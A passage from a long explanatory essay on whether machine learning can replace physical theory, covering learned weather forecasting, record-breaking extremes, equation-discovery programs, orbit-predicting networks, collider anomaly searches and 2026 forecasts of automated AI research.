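$$x(t + \Delta t) = N_\theta(x(t)).$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state of the whole atmosphere at time $t$, and $\Delta t$ is usually between 6 and 24 hours. During training, the computer gives the network a state from the reanalysis, compares its output with the state that came next, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the difference. Forty years of data at six-hour intervals contain about 58,000 states. To forecast ten days ahead in six-hour steps, the network runs 40 times, using each output as the next input.

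The network can make a forecast without a past day when the whole globe looked as it does now. In six hours, even a jet stream of 50 metres per second carries air only about 1,100 kilometres, so the next few hours over Ireland depend mostly on the air over the nearby Atlantic. The records contain thousands of storms crossing oceans, and a network can learn how such local patterns develop and combine them into a global state that has never occurred before. Van den Dool's estimate is consistent with this, because close matches are much less rare over small areas, and he suggested combining several past patterns to make a better match. The arithmetic about analogues is correct, but Hosni and Vulpiani wrongly assumed that there was no other way to learn from records.

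Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a further explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They used Lorenz's simplified model of the atmosphere, in which 8 slow variables represent large weather patterns and 256 fast ones small disturbances. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, predicted them with errors about seven times smaller than networks trained on the full data. In the full system, errors in the fast variables grow quickly and spoil the forecast of the slow ones. A network trained only on coarse data learns how small disturbances usually affect large patterns, but not how fast errors in those disturbances grow.

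Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar effect in Pangu-Weather, a learned model with versions that use different time steps. Forecasts from the 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the one-hour version. The one-hour version also has to reuse its own output 24 times as often, which may explain part of the difference. If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, Hosni and Vulpiani were correct that leaving out detail can improve a forecast, although nobody derived simplified equations in this case.

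The networks do not seem to have learned the physics in the usual sense. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one to predict earlier weather from later weather. Its predictions were useful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the ordinary version. The equations cannot do this, because friction and mixing erase information and small errors grow rapidly when a computer runs the equations in reverse. In physics-based models, very small disturbances also grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two (the butterfly effect), but none of the learned models showed this at the usual time steps.

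### ECMWF's learned forecasts

In 2018 ECMWF researchers published an early attempt to replace the whole physics-based model with a neural network. According to ECMWF's *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*, weather centres, including ECMWF itself, treated such networks as a "scientific playground" rather than a serious alternative.

ECMWF put its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into daily service on 25 February 2025, alongside the physics-based IFS. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS was up to 20 percent better than the best physics-based models on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. An ensemble version with 51 forecasts followed on 1 July. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20 percent for the ensemble too, on measures including surface temperature, and said it ran more than ten times faster than the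 physics-based ensemble. ECMWF still called the physics-based ensemble indispensable for fine detail, because AIFS used grid boxes 31 kilometres wide.

The reduction in error was up to 20 percent in the best cases and typically 5 to 15 percent for forecasts several days ahead, according to ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026). Rain forecasts improved by about 10 percent, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. AIFS also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but its errors in their strength were generally larger because it made them too weak. A second version in 2026 added ocean waves, and AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF’s key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS* reports that this version forecast waves better than the new IFS in the medium range.

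AIFS was outperforming a physics-based model that was also improving. That model's November 2024 upgrade brought the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. ECMWF's advisory committee noted in October 2025 that AIFS and several other learned models had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months. Some years are harder to forecast than others, so the decline is weak evidence of distribution shift, but it is a reason to keep checking for it.

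These results are the strongest evidence discussed so far for the prediction claim. Google Flu Trends was less accurate than a rule with one data point, while AIFS, in daily use on new weather, was more accurate than a theory that forecasters had refined for decades. The results don't test the search claim, because meteorologists chose the quantities the networks predict and nobody used the networks to look for unknown relationships.

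The support for the replacement claim is much weaker, because AIFS depends on physics in two ways. A physics-based model helped to produce its training data, which were reanalysis and seven years of ECMWF's operational analyses. Each new forecast also starts from the same estimate of the current atmosphere as the IFS. That estimate combines about 60 million observations with a previous short forecast. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that AI "shifts, rather than removes" the need for physics-based modelling, since learned forecasts would get worse if the physics-based models did.

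### Weather that breaks records

A model that learned from past weather might fail when the weather goes beyond anything in its data. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 test of this by Zhang and colleagues. They took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds in ERA5 for each place from 1979 to 2017, and checked how well three learned models forecast later weather that broke these records. Compared with ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, the models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much. Their errors grew with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented weather.

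The objection to this conclusion is that those models give a single number and are trained to predict the average of the likely outcomes. Suppose temperatures of 36, 38, 40 and 42 degrees are equally likely tomorrow and the record is 41. A forecast of 39 has the smallest average squared error, 5. It never predicts a record, and on days that reach 42 it is 3 degrees too low. Adding 3 degrees to every such forecast would make it perfect on the record days but raise its average squared error to 14. On a test that uses only days when a record fell, the forecast that is worse overall therefore scores better. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that even a perfect forecast of the average would fall further short as the records got more extreme.

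A fairer test uses ensembles, which can give a record a probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one over land in 2022. It used the Brier score, the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. In the example above, an ensemble that gives a record a 25 percent chance scores 0.19 on average, and a forecast that always rules a record out scores 0.25. For record heat three days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 24 and 21 percent better than the physics-based one.

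Between 39 and 45 percent of the heat records in the study were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the better learned ensemble, WeatherNext 2. Many weather services correct their physics-based forecasts statistically before publishing them, and a standard correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9 and 16 percent. However, the corrected forecasts' Brier score improved by only 14 percent and was still worse than those of both learned ensembles.

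Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with the physics-based one for the same year, at two to ten days ahead, using thresholds set increasingly far beyond the old records. The learned ensembles forecast heat and cold better at almost every threshold, and their lead on heat grew as the thresholds became more extreme. Their advantage on wind faded at more extreme thresholds and longer forecast ranges.

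The data used to score forecasts can also affect their ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues mostly used ERA5, which most of the learned ensembles had been trained on. When they re-examined single forecasts for 2020, changing the reference data could reverse the ranking. Wessel and colleagues also checked their results against weather station observations, which confirmed them.

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used several scoring methods to compare single forecasts of record heat, cold and wind in 2022 from three learned models and ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. The physics-based model tended to come first when they counted only cases in which a record was broken, but the learned models generally did better on scores that also count false alarms. The learned models mostly erred by missing records, while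 the physics-based model mostly erred by forecasting records that did not happen.

Neither kind of score is neutral. One score that favoured the learned models, a weighted squared error, penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. If the record is 41 degrees, a forecast of 42 on a day that reaches 40 is penalised 3 points, and a forecast of 40 on a day that reaches 42 is penalised 1. A city that opens cooling centres during heatwaves might prefer the opposite weighting, because opening them unnecessarily does less harm than being caught unprepared by a heatwave.

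For heat and cold, the evidence for the learned ensembles is stronger than the evidence against them, because the favorable tests counted both kinds of error and used forecasts that included their uncertainty. But those tests cover one year and leave out rain, and the ensembles' performance on wind and tropical cyclone strength remains doubtful. A record broken by a degree or two is also a much smaller change than several decades of warming. Shipway and colleagues, at the UK's Met Office, expect that learned climate models will need physics-based simulations for examples of future climates, because the historical record has none.

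### Forecasts straight from the instruments

Hosni and Vulpiani could still reply that a network trained on reanalysis has learned from a theory's output. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast directly from observations.

Aardvark Weather takes in readings from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons, turns them into a map of the atmosphere, steps the map forward and produces local forecasts. It needs no physics-based model to make a forecast, but it was trained partly on reanalysis, which combines past observations with a physics-based model. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) built an ensemble version whose average forecast was 11 percent more accurate than the original's. The ensemble's error score was still 71 percent worse than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble one day ahead, and 9 to 17 percent worse ten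 days ahead.

ECMWF's GraphDOP goes further by also leaving reanalysis out of training. Its developers wrote in slides that models trained in the usual way "cannot exist independently from the physics-based systems", and GraphDOP is their attempt to find out whether this dependence is necessary. It takes 12 hours of observations and predicts what the instruments will record next, including the raw radiation readings of satellites. From the observations, it learns how satellite readings relate to quantities such as temperature and wind.

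In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compared GraphDOP with the IFS at the same resolution for June 2022. In the northern middle and high latitudes, GraphDOP's typical error for temperature near the ground started at 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the IFS, and stayed smaller until the fourth day. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS was more accurate. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter, which its developers attribute partly to a lack of observations of things like snow.

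The strongest result without physics is for short forecasts over limited areas. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ObsCast, which Microsoft researchers built with a colleague from Cambridge. One network uses satellite and radar data to fill in an hourly map between weather stations. A second network predicts the following maps, in boxes about 5 kilometres wide. Neither network uses output from a physics-based model, in training or when forecasting.

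Zhao and colleagues tested ObsCast over the United States against readings from stations, including some they had kept out of training. For temperature, wind and humidity near the ground, it had smaller errors than three official physics-based models at most ranges up to 18 hours. The main exception was temperature beyond 14 hours, where the best American short-range model did slightly better. For rain, ObsCast led for four to eight hours. It also beat two global physics-based models over Europe.

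ObsCast forecasts up to 18 hours ahead, and only over land in two regions that have many instruments. At longer ranges, its errors were much larger along the Canadian border, because it receives little information about weather arriving from outside its area. A forecast for next week depends on the state of the air around the globe, including the upper air over oceans, where instruments are sparse. Shipway and colleagues also warn that a system fed only by instruments would be vulnerable when an instrument fails or its calibration changes. Google Flu Trends was similarly vulnerable to changes in Google's search engine.

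ObsCast supports a narrow version of the replacement claim, that data alone are enough for forecasts of a few hours in a well-measured region. It also shows that a weather forecast can be useful without relying on the equations at any stage. Replacing the equations throughout meteorology would require much more, because scientists also use them to reconstruct past weather, simulate future climates and explain why storms form.

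ECMWF's director-general, Florian Pappenberger, wrote in its spring 2026 newsletter that the objective was "not to replace physically based modelling, but to combine strengths". But that April, *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) presented two parallel systems, one based on physics or a mixture of physics and machine learning and the other purely learned, and stated the ambition of making the learned system work all the way from observations to forecast. If ECMWF ever switched off the physics-based system because the learned one no longer needed it, that would be much stronger evidence that data can replace theory than any forecast score.

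## Experiments on finding physical laws from data alone

Nobody has yet extracted the equations of air motion from the learned weather models, which were trained without them. A harder test is whether a program given only measurements can find the law behind them. Pendulums and planets suit this test because physicists already know the right answers. Success would show that a program can do some of a theorist's work from data, but not that science can do without theories, since the law it finds is itself a theory.

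### A program that found the energy of a pendulum

For *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), Schmidt and Lipson filmed carts on springs, a pendulum and a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another, which can swing chaotically). Motion-tracking software turned the films into positions and speeds. Their program then used a method called symbolic regression to look for a formula whose value stays constant while the device moves, as its energy does without friction. It started from random combinations of symbols such as +, ×, sine and the measured variables. It kept the formulas that fitted best, recombined and altered them, and repeated this for hours.

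A constant value is not enough to identify a law. The expression $\sin^2 x + \cos^2 x$ is always 1, whatever $x$ is. Schmidt and Lipson therefore also required a formula to predict how the variables change relative to one another. If $f(x,v)$ stays constant while a cart has position $x$ and speed $v$, then

$$\frac{dx}{dv} = -\frac{\partial f/\partial v}{\partial f/\partial x}.$$

Suppose a spring gives a cart an acceleration of $-4x$, and at some moment its position $x$ is 1 and its velocity $v$ is 2. In the next hundredth of a second, $x$ rises by 0.02 and $v$ falls by 0.04, so the ratio of the change in $x$ to the change in $v$ is −0.5. The formula $v^2 + 4x^2$, which is proportional to the cart's energy, predicts this ratio. The formula $v^2 + x^2$ predicts −2, so the program would discard it. For $\sin^2 x + \cos^2 x$, both derivatives are zero, so it predicts no ratio.

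The program found the energy formula for each device. The search for the double pendulum's formula took 30 hours on 32 processor cores, or seven to eight hours when it began with terms from the simpler devices. When Schmidt and Lipson also supplied accelerations, the program found Newton's second law for the single pendulum and for a cart on springs. They wrote that it had done this "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

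Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, dispute that statement. They proved that the published scoring rule for devices with more than two variables gives every formula the same perfect score. The rule compares the measured $dx/dy$ with the ratio of

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial y} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\frac{dx}{dy} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\frac{dy}{dx}.$$

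Multiplying the expression on the right by $dx/dy$ gives the one on the left, so the ratio equals $dx/dy$ for any $f$ whatsoever. Hillar and Sommer concluded that the program must have used a different rule, probably one that scores a formula highly if, for some position $x$ and its speed $v$,

$$\frac{dv}{dt}\frac{\partial f}{\partial v} + v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = 0.$$

This is a consequence of Hamilton's equations, a 19th-century formulation of mechanics. With a minus sign in place of the plus, it becomes Newton's second law for simple systems. *Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected their comment.

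The criticism is stronger for the double pendulum than for the cart. For a single cart, the equation above means only that $f$ does not change, which is the definition of a conserved quantity and assumes no physics. A double pendulum has two pairs of position and speed, and a quantity can stay constant because changes in one pair cancel changes in the other. Requiring the changes within one pair to cancel each other is an extra assumption that comes from physics.

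Schmidt and Lipson also steered the search by choosing which data to supply. When they supplied only positions, the program found that a pendulum moves in a circle, and when they added speeds, it found a formula for the pendulum's energy. It returned about ten candidate formulas for each device, and they picked the final one by hand. The program found the formulas itself, which is a success for the search claim, but only after people had decided what kind of law to look for.

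### Equation-finding programs up to 2026

Later programs use more prior knowledge, as their builders acknowledge. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, combines a search through formulas with checks on physical units and symmetries. Such programs still seldom recover an unfamiliar law. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) tested several on 129 problems that mix known scientific terms with invented ones, so that memorized textbook formulas are not enough. PySR, a widely used program without a language model, found the correct form in about 5 percent of cases. The best system, which used a language model, found it in 12.7 percent. The test used open-weight language models, not the strongest available.

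AI agents that can run their own checks have done better. In *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations*, Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga (2026) studied a formula for how strongly waves on deep water scatter one another. The formula takes a different form in different ranges of the wave frequencies, much as $|x-y|$ equals $x-y$ when $x$ is larger and $y-x$ when $y$ is larger. They ran 18 single agents before the formula was public. Fifteen found an expression that was correct in at least one range, but only four found the complete formula. Symbolic regression on a fixed table of values failed.

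Zhou and colleagues then had one agent direct two others and test their proposals in new ranges. Both teams found the complete formula. The same arrangement then produced a new formula for a harder case with six waves. This formula passed 140 exact tests, and the researchers verified it.

AI agents made this discovery, but not from data alone. They had a program, based on the known equations of water waves, that calculated the exact answer for any frequencies they chose. The agents found a compact formula for the consequences of a theory that physicists already had.

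### A network that predicts orbits without gravity

Kepler's ellipses gave good predictions of the planets' positions before Newton explained the orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's explanation. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers on the resulting 20 billion tokens, the units of data that a transformer reads, to predict what came next.

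The network's $R^2$ was above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. Its average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that a planet stays where it was.

Vafa and colleagues then tested what the network had learned besides how to predict positions. Newton's laws describe an orbit by the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which together make up its state. Someone who thinks in these terms can learn a new quantity from a few examples, because planets in similar states should have similar values of it. They made 100 data sets, each pairing 100 examples with a simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

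They also trained the network to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They then used PySR to find a formula that summarised the network's answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not contain the distance at all.

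A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, which may have made the force law impossible for the network to learn. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true force values from each test system, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting force law was again wrong. To check their procedure, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and PySR recovered Newton's law from its answers every time. This method had an easier task than the network, which had to work out the state from positions.

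Vafa and colleagues also gave three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions in five systems, along with ten force values for each system. The models' predictions were mostly poor, although their training data surely covered Newton's law. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Much stronger models have appeared since.

### Which assumptions change the result

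Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a rough map, in which points on a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. This makes it hard to calculate a distance and harder still to calculate a force.

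They therefore gave a new network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up because the network used its own output as input, sometimes sending a planet into the sun. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. After this training, it predicted orbits better than the version with bins.

It still did not use forces. With 100 past positions to draw on, the network's internal values contained the dimensions of each planet's ellipse almost exactly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. It was doing roughly what Kepler did, which was to fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Newton's law needs much less history. If the time step $\Delta t$ is short, the next position follows approximately from the last two:

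$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\,\frac{\vec r_i}{|\vec r_i|^3},$$

where $M$ is the mass of the star. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two past positions, they could read the gravitational force from its internal values with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the network with a long history.

The network with the long history predicted positions better than the one given two points, because it could average out the noise over many points. A developer who chose the network with the lower error on held-out orbits would therefore have picked the one that had learned ellipses.

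Liu and colleagues describe their assumptions as minimal, but they chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs two. They also gave every star the same mass. If the masses were unknown, two positions would not be enough to determine how strongly the star pulls. They found the force inside the network only by looking for it, which requires already knowing what to look for. They suggest that a network that calculates forces would work better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

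### Two laws for the same orbit

In some cases no method could find the law, because the data fit more than one. Yuan and Liu (2026) give an example in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* Under one law, the pull towards a centre weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does. Under another, it grows in proportion to the distance, as the pull of a spring does. In units where both pulls equal 1 at a distance of 1, an object that starts there, moving at right angles to the pull at a speed of 1, follows the same circle with the same timing under both laws. Both laws therefore fit a perfect recording of any length, including any part held out for testing.

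An observer can tell the laws apart by releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2, where the pull is 1/4 under the gravity-like law and 2 under the spring-like one. After 0.4 units of time, the two predicted distances differ by about 0.138. If the measurement has a typical error of 0.1, an observer who picks the closer prediction after one release will be wrong about 25 percent of the time. Averaging ten releases reduces this to about 1.5 percent.

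Schmidt and Lipson's program had this problem with real data. Given data from only fast, chaotic swings of the double pendulum, it produced the conservation of angular momentum, which is nearly true when gravity hardly matters. Given data from only gentle swings, it produced formulas that hold for small angles. It found the exact energy law only when it had both kinds of data.

The orbit network failed for a different reason. Its training data included elliptical orbits at many distances, which fit Newton's law but not a spring-like one, yet the network could predict them without using Newton's law. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) reports a similar failure. Networks with no built-in structure often failed when researchers changed the physical parameters, but networks given a general framework for energy and friction could learn the rest from the data.

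A machine that can choose its own experiments should have an advantage, because it can look for cases where the candidate laws disagree. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 12 language models in simulated rooms where one physical law had been changed, without telling them. In one room, a red and a blue ball swapped colours when they collided. GPT-6-Astra considered whether the balls exchanged colours or each flipped its own. It then collided two red balls, which would turn blue if each flipped its own colour, and they stayed red.

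GPT-6-Astra identified the changed law, with experiments to support it, in 16.7 percent of its attempts. The other 11 models never did, though Claude Opus 5 named the right law without adequate evidence in 16.7 percent of its attempts. Much of the difficulty was noticing that something needed explaining. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra to look for a changed law and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6 percent.

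### Collisions that physicists throw away

Anderson thought physicists lacked the data to test their ideas. Two years after his essay, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva began colliding protons at record energies, and its physicists had far more data than they could keep. Carroll wrote in 2008 that it would produce about 10 petabytes a second and store about 15 petabytes a year, or about 1.5 seconds' worth of output.

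Bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second inside ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at the LHC. A system called the trigger selects which crossings to keep. Fast electronics cut the number to about 100,000 a second within a few microseconds, and computers then cut it further, to about 1,000 a second in the late 2010s, or one in 40,000. Physicists set the selection rules in advance, largely by using theory to predict which particles a rare and interesting event would leave behind. One rule might keep any crossing that produces a muon (a heavy relative of the electron) above a certain momentum, and another might keep any crossing with two energetic photons.

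The search for the Higgs boson shows what this approach can do. Theorists had predicted the particle in 1964. Their theory did not give its mass, but for any given mass it gave the rate at which collisions would produce the particle and the ways it would decay. Roughly two in a thousand Higgs bosons of the mass eventually found should turn into two photons. If the photons have energies $E_1$ and $E_2$ and fly apart at an angle $\theta$, the mass of the particle they came from is

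$$m = \sqrt{2E_1E_2(1-\cos\theta)}.$$

Two photons with energies of 70 and 60 GeV, a unit used in particle physics, that fly apart at 149 degrees have a combined mass of about 125 GeV. Most photon pairs come from other processes, and their masses spread smoothly over a wide range, while pairs from a Higgs boson cluster around one value. In July 2012, ATLAS and CMS both announced such a peak near 125 GeV, along with matching evidence from other decays. Chance alone would produce so strong a signal about once in 3.5 million tries. Only a few hundred of the tens of thousands of photon pairs came from the Higgs, and physicists could detect them because they knew from theory where to look.

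### Searches without a target theory

Physicists have also looked for anything unusual, without a particular new particle in mind. Experiments at the Tevatron, an American collider, ran such searches in the 2000s. In 2018 ATLAS reported a search that sorted collisions into more than 700 classes by the particles they produced and compared over 100,000 regions of the data with the predictions of known physics. Across that many regions, chance alone should produce about 135 excesses of at least three standard deviations, the size that physicists usually call evidence. ATLAS allowed for this, as geneticists do when they scan a genome, and planned to test any striking excess on new data. It found no significant excess, and neither did a similar search that CMS reported in 2020.

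These searches don't target a particular theory, but they depend heavily on simulations based on the Standard Model, the established theory of particles, to predict what ordinary collisions look like. An error in a simulation can therefore look like a discovery. At the Tevatron, physicists traced some of the mismatches they found between data and predictions to flaws in their simulations.

In a newer method that needs less theory, physicists train a network to distinguish collisions in a narrow range of masses from collisions with slightly higher or lower masses. The network has little to distinguish if the range contains only ordinary collisions, but if a new particle produces extra ones, it can learn what is unusual about them and select similar collisions. Suppose 300 new collisions are hidden among 100,000 ordinary ones. The random variation in the ordinary ones is about 316, so the excess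 is too small to tell apart from chance. If the network keeps 30 percent of the new collisions and 1 percent of the ordinary ones, 90 new ones remain among 1,000 ordinary ones, where the random variation is only about 32. ATLAS published a search of this type in 2020, and CMS published one with several related methods in 2024. Neither found a significant excess.

By 2026 no search without a target theory had found a particle beyond the Standard Model, and neither had the much more numerous LHC searches aimed at particular theories, such as supersymmetry. The discovery of the Higgs boson shows that a good theory makes a search far more powerful, but since then a theory's popularity has been a poor guide to where new particles are.

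The case for searching without a target is that a search aimed at one theory can easily miss anything that theory does not predict. The trigger, which selects the collisions to keep, makes this worse because no later analysis can recover the ones it discards. In 2024 CMS added a small neural network to its trigger that had learned from an unfiltered sample what ordinary collisions look like. The network keeps some of the collisions that look least ordinary, even if they match none of the usual rules.

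Physicists have found important particles without looking for them. In 1936 Carl Anderson and Seth Neddermeyer discovered the muon in cosmic rays, the particles that reach Earth from space. No theory had predicted it. But Hideki Yukawa had recently proposed a particle of about the same mass that would hold the atomic nucleus together, and many physicists mistook the muon for it until experiments in the 1940s showed that muons hardly interact with nuclei.

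## Current forecasts that AI will do scientific research, and the tests so far

Programs that search data for equations do one part of a physicist's job. Some AI companies and forecasters now expect AI to do nearly all of a scientist's job within a few years, including choosing which questions to study. Most tests so far have been on AI research itself, because AI companies can measure their own work and experiments on software need no laboratory.

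### How the new prediction differs from Anderson's

Anderson thought that scientists would stop needing theories, whereas today's forecasters expect machines to propose the theories, run the experiments and check the results. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a "virtual biologist" in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He wrote that it would do everything biologists do, including designing experiments and having robots or people carry them out, rather than serve as a tool for analysing data.

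The same evidence can therefore count differently for the two predictions. An AI system that worked out how a disease develops and confirmed it by experiment would support the new forecasts but not the claim that data would replace theory. The same is true of a program that finds a physical law. Google Flu Trends is almost no evidence about the new forecasts, since it wasn't designed to form or test hypotheses. Language models also start with a lot of existing theory. The search claim applies best to the new forecasts, because a machine that can test ideas with little effort can try unlikely ones.

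### Who expects what, and by when

The forecasts with the nearest dates concern AI research. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published its latest, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in November. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

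These dates have moved a lot in one year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one author's forecast for an earlier milestone, AI that replaces human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The main reason for the November change was a single estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Less than three months earlier, progress that fast had less than a 4 percent chance under even the group's most aggressive model.

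Lifland and colleagues checked the new date with several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their model, restricted to scenarios that match the Anthropic estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Most of these methods use the Anthropic estimate or Anthropic's data about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

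OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. This is a goal more than a forecast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had, by its own measurements, reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That same weekend OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, so OpenAI could miss the March 2028 date by choice.

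Forecasts for science in general are looser. Amodei expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after sufficiently powerful AI arrives, which he thought could be as early as 2026. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in a television interview in April 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In January 2026 Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's science programme, said that science was "entering a new acceleration phase" (OpenAI, 2026). These people raise money on such prospects, but they have also seen models that outsiders have not.

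Others expect slower change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compiled the list of studies with leaked test data, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI's large effects would take decades because people and institutions adapt more slowly than software improves. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expected AI tools to bring a year or more of rapid progress but no runaway acceleration. Naam (2026) was also sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

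Unlike Anderson's essay, most of these forecasts have dates, but several would still be hard to score:

| Forecast | By when | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | 2027 | Which of two research teams a company would prefer, which outsiders may never learn |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks (Lifland and colleagues) | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 | Comparisons with experts in many fields |
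| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | March 2028 | Probably the company's own measurements |
| More significant discoveries (OpenAI) | From 2028, with no end date | Scientists' opinions of what is significant |
| 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 (Amodei) | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Agreement on when that was and how fast biology would have moved anyway |
| Large effects take decades (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Decades | Economic and scientific records over that time |

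### Measurements inside the companies

OpenAI's researchers hand many tasks to AI agents, programs that can write and run code without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success varied widely by type of work, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

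OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Suppose agents succeed at 80 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of unusual ones, and never improve. If routine tasks make up a fifth of what researchers hand over, the success rate is

$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.24,$$

and if they make up half, it is 0.45. Researchers who learned what agents are good at could therefore produce most of the reported rise. The bias can also run the other way. In September OpenAI reported that its staff were delegating higher-level and longer tasks over time, which would hide some of the improvement. The figures are good evidence that agents now do a large amount of real work. They are weaker evidence about whole research projects, since people still set the priorities and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

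OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. Answers to such surveys may be inaccurate. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. In METR's own 2025 experiment, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI tools from early that year, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

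Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, pointed out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. A standard formula from economics shows why. Suppose research output is proportional to

$$(\text{code})^{s} \times (\text{other work})^{1-s},$$

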